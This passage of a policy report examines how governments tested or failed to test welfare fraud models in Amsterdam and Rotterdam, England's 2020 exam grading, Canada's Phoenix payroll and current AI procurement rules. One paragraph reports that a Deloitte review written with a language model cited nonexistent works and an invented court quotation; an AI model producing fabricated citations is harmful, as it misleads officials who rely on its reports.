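The city's Participation Council, a 15-member panel of benefit recipients and their advocates, thought the whole aim was wrong. City staff first presented the plan to the panel in autumn 2021, and its objections led them to cut the number of inputs and exclude age. In March 2022 the panel wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model looked for errors of any kind, so the fraud rate is not quite the right comparison, but a rare target does lower a model's precision.

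The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, said the city had done everything the responsible-AI world recommends and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. The panel's distrust may be typical of people on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which even a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI, and they still rejected its use.

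The tests could show whether the model met the city's goal, but not whether the city should score applicants at all. Elected councillors might have settled that question, but the city told them about the project only in March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot. The panel had advised against scoring applicants 15 months before the live pilot, and following that advice would have spared some of them a needless investigation.

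After stopping the project, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, objected that returning to them was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the panel, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the panel had always said so. The city promised a report on caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

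### Rotterdam's unused test

Rotterdam built its model with the consultancy Accenture and began using it in 2017 to score about 30,000 welfare recipients. The model combined 500 small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before, into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city selected roughly the 1,000 highest scorers for investigation. The 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The model was trained to predict any breach of the rules, deliberate or accidental.

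Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether particular genders, age groups, districts or relationship statuses were over-represented among the highest scorers. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it.

The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in 2021, when the fraud model had been running for about four years. The auditors found that nobody had overall responsibility for the city's algorithms, that developers and users did not coordinate enough, and that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods. They could not trace which ethical choices had gone into the fraud model, and recipients could not see what part it had played in their selection. The auditors also warned that low literacy could act as a stand-in for other characteristics and bias the results.

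The city accepted all six recommendations. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, it maintained it had critically examined whether its variables were discriminatory, though the auditors had found that it did not record this well. The auditors later returned at the council's request, and their second report was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

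Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of welfare recipients had broken a rule. If "50% more accurate" means finding one and a half times as many rule-breakers, about 315 of every 1,000 people selected would have broken a rule, compared with 210 at random. The city would have investigated the other 685 even though they had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy chart for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the city's figure is right, but the gain was small for a system that ranked every welfare recipient.

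The city put the model on hold in mid-2021. It had changed the variables four times, but its own tests still found bias it could not remove. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes) dates the end of the model to 2023, after the journalists' investigation. The city was redesigning the model in the meantime, which may explain the later date.

### How journalists reran the model

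It took Lighthouse Reports nearly two years to get the material for its reconstruction. Rotterdam eventually handed over the source code and the trained model, but refused to release the training data on privacy grounds. It sent charts summarising the data instead, and the journalists found the underlying records, without names or postcodes, in the code of the web page that displayed them. They then proceeded as follows:

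1. They gave the model the records and recorded each person's risk score.
2. They treated the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city had in its own code.
3. They compared how often people in different groups scored above that line.
4. They made two copies of the records, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both.
5. They repeated the experiment with other characteristics, and with artificial records that resembled the real ones.

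The fourth step tests whether a characteristic itself changes the score. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the journalists changed only whether someone had a child, the ratio fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other facts associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The Dutch language requirement had a larger effect of its own. People who had not passed it were almost twice as likely to be rated high risk, and still more than 1.5 times as likely when only that variable changed.

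The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. When they edited every record to describe a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to rate a person high risk as when every record described a single Dutch man.

Age affected the risk score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the model had learned very little about young people, because only 52 people in the training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with about 7% of the city's welfare recipients.

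These results show who scored higher, but not who was wrongly accused. The journalists did not have the outcome of each investigation, so they could not check whether young people broke the rules more often. They had only one yearly version of the model, and some of the hypothetical people they created may be unlike anyone on welfare. They tested the model on people who had already been investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule, more than twice the share in the random sample.

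In Amsterdam, the same newsroom worked the other way round:

| | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the data through the model | The journalists | The city, using the journalists' tests |
| Individual records | Yes, released by accident | No, only totals for each group |
| Results of investigations | No | Yes, as totals |
| What the method could measure | Who scored higher | Who was wrongly flagged more often |
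| Main weakness | Unrepresentative people | Trust in the city's figures |

Amsterdam could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, although the differences did not change the main findings. Its arrangement protects privacy and gives error rates for each group, so it is the better method for future audits if an independent body can inspect the city's calculations. Either method needs the agency to cooperate, and Parliament's committee on the childcare benefits scandal never received the Dutch tax administration's model.

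Rotterdam could have found its system's bias before launch without a reconstruction. Van Schie and colleagues argue that anyone could have identified it by examining the input categories and their history in Dutch welfare policy. That is convincing for the roughly 20 language variables, since language is an obvious stand-in for ethnic origin, but less so for parenthood, because most of the effect came from other inputs. The city could have found the parenthood gap by adding parenthood to the script it already had.

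### England's 2020 exam grades

The British government cancelled England's school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to find another way to grade A levels, which decide university places, and GCSEs, which students take at 16. Teachers sent in the grade they expected each student to achieve and ranked the students in each subject.

Ofqual explained its method and its tests in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). The method took three steps:

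1. Collect the grades that the school's earlier students had achieved in the subject, over three years for A levels.
2. Adjust this pattern for differences between the earlier exam results of this year's students and those of previous years.
3. Hand out the resulting grades in the order in which teachers had ranked the students.

In Ofqual's example, a school had 89 students over three years, of whom six got an A* and four failed. If 30 similar students take the subject in 2020, the school receives about two A* grades (30 × 6 ÷ 89) and one fail (30 × 4 ÷ 89). The third-best student cannot get an A*, and the lowest-ranked student fails, however well either would have done in the exam. The teacher's proposed grade makes no difference unless the group is small.

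Ofqual had reasons for not accepting teachers' grades as they were. On 31 March the education secretary had asked it to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools had been more generous than others, so accepting their grades would have been unfair to students at stricter schools. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades.

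Ofqual tested 11 versions of its approach by using earlier data to predict the 2019 grades. It compared them mainly on how often they predicted the exact grade each student had achieved, and it preferred a method that all the exam boards could apply in the same way. But it had fitted every version to the national grade pattern, so they all matched that pattern before the comparison began. The pattern also does not depend on who gets which grade, so it would stay the same if two students swapped an A and a D.

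A more serious flaw in the test was that it ranked students by their marks in the real 2019 exams, because Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for that year. Teachers in 2020 had to rank students without exam marks. Ofqual described tied marks as the only limitation of this substitution, though its summary of the tests did note that the accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. The figures are therefore probably too high in this respect, but they may be too low in others because the tests left out the special treatment of small groups and, for most GCSEs, used less past data.

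| Qualification | Subjects tested | Subjects with over 90% of students within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| A level | 55 | 51 |
| GCSE | 22 | 12 |

The A-level figures leave out schools with fewer than 10 students in the subject. In GCSE English and mathematics, at least 99% of students were within one grade of the grade they earned. But this measure counts a student who earned an A and received a B as accurate, and a university offer can depend on that difference. If a method gave the exact grade 60% of the time, independently in each subject, only about 22% of students taking three A levels would receive three correct grades.

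Ofqual argued that the method was broadly as accurate as ordinary marking, because examiners also disagree. This is a fair comparison of error rates, but a student who doubts an examiner's mark can ask for the paper to be reviewed. In 2020 there was no paper to review, and a student could receive a lower grade because of other people's results.

Other choices made sense on average but could be wrong for individuals. Ofqual ignored whether a school had been improving, because only 0.8% of schools had improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016. It found no systematic bias between groups of students, but individual students could still get the wrong grade if errors cancelled out across their group. For groups of fewer than 15 students, the method gave more weight to teachers' grades, which were usually generous, so students in small classes had an advantage. The adjustments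 were larger for better-off students at the top grades, A and A*, and the trend reversed at lower grades, according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020).

In a later analysis, Ofqual (2020) wrote that unusual students, such as one much stronger than anyone else at the school, had been a concern throughout development and that their calculated grades might be unreliable. *Ofqual's Summer Symposium, Slide 12*, published by the higher education think tank HEPI, warned in advance that exam boards might lower as many as 30% of teachers' grades.

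On results day, 13 August 2020, about 39% of calculated A-level grades were lower than the teachers' grades. The government abandoned the calculation method four days later. Each student kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than those of previous years, but did not introduce substantial new bias. Nobody can count how many students the calculation misgraded, because none of them sat the exam. Ofqual's test was a reasonable basis for choosing between versions of its method, but a much weaker one for telling an individual student that their grade was right.

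### Canada's cancelled pilot

Canada's federal government launched Phoenix, a payroll system for about 290,000 employees, in 2016. IBM adapted commercial payroll software for the department responsible, Public Services and Procurement Canada. Phoenix underpaid some employees, overpaid others and left some without pay.

The Auditor General of Canada (2018), in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System*, traced the failure to choices made years before launch. The government had approved C$155 million to build the system, but in 2012 IBM estimated the cost at C$274 million. The department's executives removed or postponed functions, cut staff and shortened the timetable instead of asking for more money. The missing functions included processing requests for retroactive pay, which employees receive when, for example, a new pay agreement covers past months.

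The department had planned to test Phoenix in practice through a pilot with a single department. It cancelled the pilot because the software still had serious defects, but it did not postpone the national launch, which the defects gave even more reason to delay. Nobody independent of the project reviewed whether the system was ready. The head of the department relied on the project's own executives, who were also responsible for meeting the budget and schedule. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

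By June 2017, outstanding pay errors in Phoenix exceeded C$520 million. The government had expected the system to save about C$70 million a year. In July 2018, a Senate committee estimated that Phoenix could cost C$2.2 billion in unplanned spending by 2023.

### What four hand-picked cases can support

Amsterdam's model passed a bias test on past applications and then failed a live one, so passing a test on past data does not guarantee a fair system. But four cases are too few to show how often tests prevent harm, or how much more a pilot finds than a test on past data.

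The cases also differ in ways that may matter more than how they were tested. Amsterdam's officials were working soon after the childcare benefits scandal, on a project that cost little to abandon. Canadian officials had to replace an ageing payroll system, and Ofqual had about five months to produce grades for every student. Amsterdam might have stopped its project because its tests were good, or because its politicians had strong reasons to fear another scandal.

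Cases like these also attract attention because something went wrong or somebody objected. A system that passed its tests and then worked well would rarely interest an auditor or a journalist, and neither would a good system that officials dropped because of a misleading test. Amsterdam's system could be an example of the second kind if the gaps in its pilot were due to chance. Robodebt also had a pilot and went ahead, so a list of projects with pilots would include both launched and dropped systems.

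A fair estimate would need a list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those later abandoned. The Netherlands has part of such a list in its public algorithm register, where the City of Amsterdam described Smart Check before the pilot ended. Researchers could follow the registered projects to see how each one was tested and what happened afterwards, provided that agencies also registered the projects they cancelled early.

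## Current rules, and interviews with the officials who apply them

The Dutch register shows outsiders which algorithms a public body uses. Several governments also require officials to examine a system before they adopt it, but the requirements vary widely.

| Rules | Systems with fixed rules | What officials record about goals | What they record about harm from errors | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
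| US federal memoranda, 2025 | Excluded | Purpose and expected benefit | Effects on privacy and civil rights | The official who must sign to accept the risk |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Mostly excluded | Intended purpose | Risks to the groups affected | Nobody outside the public body |
| Canada's directive | Included | Reasons for automating | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they can be undone | The department's head, or the Treasury Board for the riskiest systems |
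| UK transparency standard | Partly included | Reason for using the tool | Risks and how staff reduce them | Nobody |
| Australia's AI policy | Mostly excluded | Purpose | Risks to people | The agency's own managers |

The second column matters because Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS all followed rules that people had written. The American definition of AI excludes software that only applies such rules, however many people it affects. The definition probably covers Idaho's care-budget formula, because it makes no exception for simple learned models.

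### The American purchasing rules

US federal agencies buy AI under *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually cited as M-25-22. It applies to contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts once an agency extends them. As of July 2026, the White House list of memoranda showed no replacement. OMB's later memorandum on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), cites M-25-22.

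The strongest requirement in M-25-22 is that an agency evaluating a system independently must use test data that it has defined itself, withheld from the vendor and made as similar as possible to what the system will process in use. A vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its product to pass them. Similarity matters because, for example, the share of fraud in the test data affects a fraud detector's measured precision.

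The other requirements are looser. Agencies must test competing bids only "to the greatest extent practicable". They may let the vendor do the later testing if the results are detailed enough for someone else to verify, again where practicable. They must ask whether their performance measures match the outcomes they want, but only when considering vendor incentives based on those measures. Officials outside the project can review a planned purchase and give "feedback", but M-25-22 gives them no power to block it.

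A companion memorandum of the same date governs how agencies use AI, and it has more force. It applies to "high-impact" uses, in which the software's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Agencies must presume that fraud detection and decisions about benefits are high-impact. Before launch, they must test the system and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefit, data quality and possible effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment but can only comment on it. A named official then signs to accept the risk, or declines to sign. An agency that does not meet the minimum practices must stop using the system.

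The impact assessment includes the agency's own costs and expected savings. Officials do not have to estimate how many people the system will wrongly accuse or how much a false accusation would harm each of them.

Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though staff should still follow the practices where practicable. In Amsterdam's three-month pilot, the model's flags could lead to investigations of real applicants. A similar American pilot could go ahead without a full impact assessment.

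The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has also had a standard contract clause for AI since October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause lets the government run automated tests on a language model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems. The contractor must also report any change that materially worsens bias or performance within seven days. Under the Horizon contract, by contrast, the Post Office depended on Fujitsu to reveal faults. GSA's clause lets the buyer suspend a model, but someone in the agency still has to run the tests and decide whether the results justify suspension.

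### Europe, Canada, Britain and Australia

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. High-risk systems include AI that helps decide whether people qualify for public benefits, or whether to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The public body has to describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. It then notifies a national supervisory authority, which does not have to approve the assessment.

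No public body has to do this yet. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments may make testing easier in the meantime. They extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). South Wales Police could not interpret its constable's bias review because the force had deleted the data on passers-by.

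Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, first issued in 2019, comes closest to making officials consider the consequences of a wrong decision. They complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects would last and whether the government could reverse them. The score from their answers places the system at one of four levels, and officials must publish the result. Under the directive as it stood in 2024, a system at the third level needed approval from the department's head, and one at the fourth needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

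The score also depends on safeguards that the project team reports. A system with 52% of the possible impact points falls in the third level, which starts just above 50%. If the team claims at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, a 15% deduction moves the system to the second level, where it needs no senior approval. The deduction is sensible if the safeguards work, but the team describing them also wants the system approved.

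Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mainly requires central government departments to publish records describing their tools, why they use them, the data involved and the risks. Nobody has to approve a record before the tool goes live. In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January, which it considered too slow. Outsiders can use the records to question a system, but usually only after the department has chosen it.

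Australia's federal AI policy, whose second version took effect in December 2025, calls for impact assessments of certain uses, including those that materially influence official decisions, and leaves responsibility with each agency. In late 2024 the Attorney-General's Department consulted on the wider legal framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt royal commission had recommended. A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations under the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Robodebt's recipients could have learned from such a statement that software was using their tax data, but the Act does not require an agency to explain why the calculation is lawful.

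### What American agencies did by the deadline

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact systems or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters at the technology news site asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their public lists of AI uses:

- Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It had retired four others or moved them back to development.
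- Labor listed a single high-impact use, which removes personal information from documents, and said it had paused or ended any that fell short.
- NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed that the independent review was unfinished.
- The State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had no information about how people could appeal.
- The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had posted no update.

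Agencies write the entries on these lists themselves, so a completed row is good evidence that an agency did the paperwork but much weaker evidence that it ran a demanding test.

Some agencies complied by deciding that a system was no longer high-impact, which exempted it from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for its records management system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. That may well be right for a general office assistant. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) counted 445 high-impact ones. Agencies had judged another 110 uses not to be high-impact although they belonged to categories presumed to be, roughly one for every four classed as high-impact.

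Many of those agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the lists, told FedScoop this was an extremely narrow definition. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, preferred to ask whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. Her test is easier to apply to a model such as Amsterdam's, which chose whom to investigate and left the final decision to people. The companion memorandum lets a system be labelled high-impact even when a person makes the decision, but an agency that wants to avoid the label can still say the person relied mainly on other evidence.

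This argument can extend even to recruitment. The companion memorandum lists pre-employment screening among the uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category.

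Formal exemptions have been rare so far. FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department had waived the independent review even though it did not class the tool as high-impact.

### Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework has already been a test of whether legal checks improved after Robodebt. The framework, which began in 2018, penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet job-search requirements. Software applies fixed rules to record each failure and suspend payments, and repeated failures can end a person's benefit.

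In 2022 Parliament changed the law so that officials could choose whether to cancel a payment, which meant they had to consider the person's circumstances. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not change its process to match. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

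The department also commissioned a review of the framework from Deloitte, published in 2025. The reviewers could not properly trace the system's business rules back to the legislation. They also found software defects and criticised the system's punitive assumptions about people who missed a requirement. An academic later noticed that the review cited works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from the Robodebt court case. Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model, issued a corrected version in October 2025 and repaid part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department maintained that the corrections did not affect the findings, and the Ombudsman had reached the conclusion about unlawful cancellations separately.

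The record is mixed compared with Robodebt. Cancellations continued for a year after the royal commission reported in July 2023, even though its report was about officials who had failed to check an automated process against the statute. But the department stopped the cancellations without a court order and published a critical review. The Ombudsman also examined whether the process was legal, which the office had failed to do with Robodebt in 2017. Far fewer people lost money than under Robodebt.

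The mistake also arose four years after launch, when Parliament changed the law and the software stayed the same. Rules that apply when an agency buys or approves a system cannot catch this kind of error. The agency needs someone whose job is to check the software each time the law changes, and a written record of which section of the Act each business rule implements makes that check possible.

### Purchases that never reach a reviewer

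Official lists do not show how officials make purchasing decisions, so researchers have interviewed them. Between December 2023 and June 2024, Johnson and colleagues held interviews of 60 to 90 minutes in seven of the eight American cities they invited. Five of the seven could not develop AI themselves, so almost everything depended on how they bought it.

An IT leader whom the researchers call Adrian said his department often learned of cheap purchases made without a tender only after the fact. He had little power to control, or even see, what departments bought below the price limit. The tools included free services such as ChatGPT, paid subscriptions and donated products. New Orleans had received predictive policing software from Palantir as a "philanthropic gift".

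A higher-risk tool could take the same route. But in another city, a manager said that even a donated product went through central review because it still came with a contract. Cities can therefore close this gap with ordinary administrative rules, without new technical expertise.

*AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar gaps described by officials elsewhere. The paper examines Canada's directive and a World Economic Forum checklist, and draws on conversations with officials who had seen them used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. One city had used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood. The study covered one square, so its cost was below the threshold for a full procurement. In another case, an agency bought software to help caseworkers manage welfare claims. The product used AI to decide which cases staff would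 see first, but nobody had expected AI when the purchase began, so the agency never applied the checks for AI.

In Brazil, government developers build most public-sector AI themselves, so a checklist attached to purchasing does not cover it. Many officials also do not know whether a system counts as risky enough to require the checks. An official in charge of AI procurement said the office was asked this more often than any other question. Some agencies did not know that the checklist existed.

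Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside the formal tender process. The interviews support the claim that this happens in several cities and that staff consider it common, but they cannot establish a proportion because nobody counted the purchases. A researcher could estimate the proportion by comparing a city's payment-card and subscription records with its list of reviewed systems.

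### Refusing a vendor

Three of the seven cities had already changed how they bought AI. They added questions to tenders, adopted model contract terms from the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments, or set up a separate AI review outside the formal procurement process. Unlike the tender questions and contract terms, the separate review could cover free and cheap tools.

The review's effect depended on whether reviewers could block a purchase. In a city where purchases needed the reviewers' approval, an IT director, Rebecca, refused to buy from a vendor that called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead after vendors had failed to meet the city's standards.

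Vendors often refused requests, even from cities that knew what to ask for. Three interviewees could not get accuracy figures broken down by groups such as race or sex. After the *Bridges* ruling, a British police force without those figures would have to find another way to check for bias. Other interviewees could not find out whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data, or could not stop it from doing so.

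Existing contracts left cities in a weaker position. Vendors added AI features to software that cities already used, and six interviewees had struggled to switch off features built into essential systems. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. A city can do that when a product has several competitors, but it cannot so easily drop the software that runs its payroll.

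These accounts come from buyers only. A vendor might have had a better reason for refusing than the official remembered or knew. The interviewees also needed their cities' permission to take part, so a city with an embarrassing system had reason to decline. The problems may be worse in cities the researchers could not reach, but the study cannot show this. It also did not follow any purchase through to the residents the software affected, so it cannot show whether a city whose reviewers can refuse a purchase harms fewer people than one whose reviewers only advise.

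### Vendors' own test data

When vendors did report performance, they usually measured it on their own private data. Most public-sector tasks have no standard test set, so a city could not compare two vendors. Jennifer, a privacy specialist, said she had asked for a model's R-squared, the share of variation in an outcome that the model explains, but could not tell whether the answer was good. Her colleagues in other cities wanted fixed thresholds, but the available guidance deliberately leaves each city to set its own.

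Buyers could run their own tests of a product, as M-25-22 requires of federal agencies in independent evaluations. Four of the 19 interviewees described doing so. One department ran a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so staff devised their own measures. Seven interviewees thought monitoring and audits were the vendor's job, though a vendor has little reason to publicise a bad result.

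To fill this gap, the GovAI Coalition wrote its 23-question factsheet for vendors. Kuehnert and colleagues tested how much buyers can learn from it. Two researchers scored the 39 completed copies on a three-point scale from a published rubric and resolved disagreements by discussion. Nine of the interviewees came from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors did best at explaining what a product was for, and 16 of the 39 received full marks. On training data, 22 received the lowest score, 10 the middle score and seven the highest. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

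Of the 39 factsheets, 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 named a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure for it. None of the figures that vendors did give came from a public dataset. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test cases. Another answered the performance question with the time its product saved in writing reports, which does not show whether the reports were correct.

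Vendors told the researchers that competitors could obtain their answers under public records laws, and small firms worried about this most. Some vendors had built their products on another company's language model and did not know what data that company had used. A stricter form would not get this information from them, so the buyer would have to test the finished product.

The scores measure how much vendors disclosed. A vendor that gave a short answer may have a good product, and nobody checked whether the detailed answers were true. The Coalition mostly checks whether a form is complete. The researchers volunteered with the Coalition during the study and shared early findings with its members. That gave them good access and some reason to judge the factsheet favorably, but their results are unflattering.

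The factsheet, then, mostly fails as a way to assess a system before purchase. Officials found it more useful for starting a conversation. One said a vendor had answered imperfectly but honestly because it trusted the agency not to use the form as a trap. The study did not compare purchases made with and without factsheets, so it is unclear whether those conversations led to better decisions. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend adding independent audits, system tests or pilots.

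### Who can judge the answers

Better forms help only if somebody in the agency can judge the vendors' answers. Zick and colleagues asked a Harvard research group to find ways of satisfying the World Economic Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks relied on interpreting a requirement narrowly. A purchasing officer could accept in good faith a vendor's claim that its model was too complex to explain, although simpler models are often just as accurate. The officer could also accept a description of the training data for a vaccine priority tool that gave people's age, sex and race but omitted how many were front-line workers or had weak immune systems.

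Canada's requirement that staff test data for "unintended data biases" has the same weakness. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending assesses 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants and is wrong about 100 people in each group. It is 90% accurate for both, which a vendor could present as proof of fairness. But if the 100 misjudged black defendants are all rated dangerous and the 100 misjudged white defendants are all rated safe, the mistakes put black defendants in prison and keep white defendants out. To catch this, an official needs to know enough to ask which way the errors went.

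Zick and colleagues compare a checklist to a pilot's, which reminds a trained person not to skip a step but does not teach anyone to fly. Some governments had expert units that other departments could consult, but officials said it was hard to persuade purchasers to come to them early. Those units were handling only a few AI purchases a year at the time. US agencies alone now list about 3,600 uses of AI, though many are research projects or small trials.

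The paper provides weaker evidence than the city study. It does not report how many conversations the researchers had or how they analysed them, and the checklists may have changed since 2024. But the Harvard exercise does not depend on what officials chose to say, and anyone can repeat it on a current form.

Since even experts miss things, the paper also recommends publishing details of training data, performance and later monitoring so that outsiders can find mistakes. The officials had shared relatively little. The American rules do not require agencies to publish their impact assessments, only summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The US Department of Labor keeps its assessment forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop.

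## Which checks would have caught which failures

Most of the current rules make officials complete a form, sign it or show it to a colleague before a system goes live. Several of the failed projects skipped steps like these, but that alone does not show that the steps would have prevented the harm. A check would plausibly have prevented a failure only if it meets three conditions:

- The information existed before launch, or officials could have obtained it.
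- The check would have revealed the fault that did the harm.
- Someone with the power to stop the project would have seen the result.

Robodebt shows why the last condition matters. Staff found out in 2014 that averaged debts rarely matched those worked out by hand, but the proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging.

Meeting all three conditions doesn't prove that a check would have prevented the failure. A minister can see a bad test result and approve the project anyway, so we can say only that the check would have given somebody a fair chance to stop it.

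### Six checks against four systems

In the table, "not done" includes checks that no inquiry, audit or judgment mentions. The Dutch column covers the risk model but not the all-or-nothing recovery of benefits, which came earlier and needs separate treatment.

| Check | Robodebt | Dutch model | Horizon | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent written legal advice, attached to the proposal | Done and withheld: in-house lawyers doubted averaging, but Cabinet never saw their advice | Not done: staff decided for themselves that they could reuse the data | Would not have caught it: the faults were in the software | Done and overridden: an agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the fraud rules |
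| Back-test on settled cases | Done and overridden: 95% of debts differed, and work sped up | Not done: nobody tested the risk indicators | Would not have caught it: many faults came with later releases or depended on timing | Not done: the agency learned its error rate by reviewing findings afterwards |
| Error-cost calculation | Not done: the budget proposal counted savings | Not done: the business case counted benefits not paid out | Would not have caught it: nobody had recorded how often Horizon was wrong | Not done: the tender put lower operating costs first |
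| Pilot with a stop rule that tracks people | Not done: the pilot had no stop rule, and nobody traced those who did not reply | Not done: the office used the model at once | Not done: the pilot began as a trial of a benefits card | Not done: no limited trial of automatic findings is on record |
| Contract rights to data, source code and audit | Would not have caught it: the department wrote the rule | Would not have caught it: the office ran the model itself | Not done: the Post Office paid for data and relied on Fujitsu to explain faults | Would not have caught it: the agency wrote the rules |
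| Outside body able to refuse launch | Not done: the Ombudsman investigated after launch | Not done: the data protection authority reported seven years later | Not done: the Post Office accepted the system itself | Not done: federal officials ruled against it two years later |

The lawyers in the first row worked for the agencies, so strictly speaking nobody obtained independent advice on any of the four cases. Such advice would very likely have caught the problem with Robodebt quickly. In June 2016 the Ombudsman's office asked about a 10% recovery fee that the online system would add automatically if someone did not respond. Human Services staff passed the question to their lawyers, and six days later a lawyer advised that charging the fee this way would not satisfy the Act, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Nobody asked the same lawyers before launch whether the debt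 itself was lawful.

Legal advice would not catch a scheme that was lawful but inaccurate, though. Terry Carney, who ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member in 2017, tests Australia's reforms in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) by imagining a future scheme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality. Ministers who had received proper advice could have asked Parliament to change the Act. The debts would then have been lawful but just as inaccurate, and only the comparison with manual cases would have revealed the problem. The Dutch recovery rule, which the courts had approved, was a real case of this kind.

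Back-tests have a different weakness because they inherit the judgments in the old cases. Dutch officials had decided past applications under the all-or-nothing approach, so a back-test would have counted a parent with a missing signature as a correct hit. In Michigan, old files could have shown that the agency's rules confused mistakes with fraud, but not how many people would miss a questionnaire in an online account they no longer used. Only a pilot on live cases could have revealed that, and only if staff telephoned or visited some of the people who had not answered.

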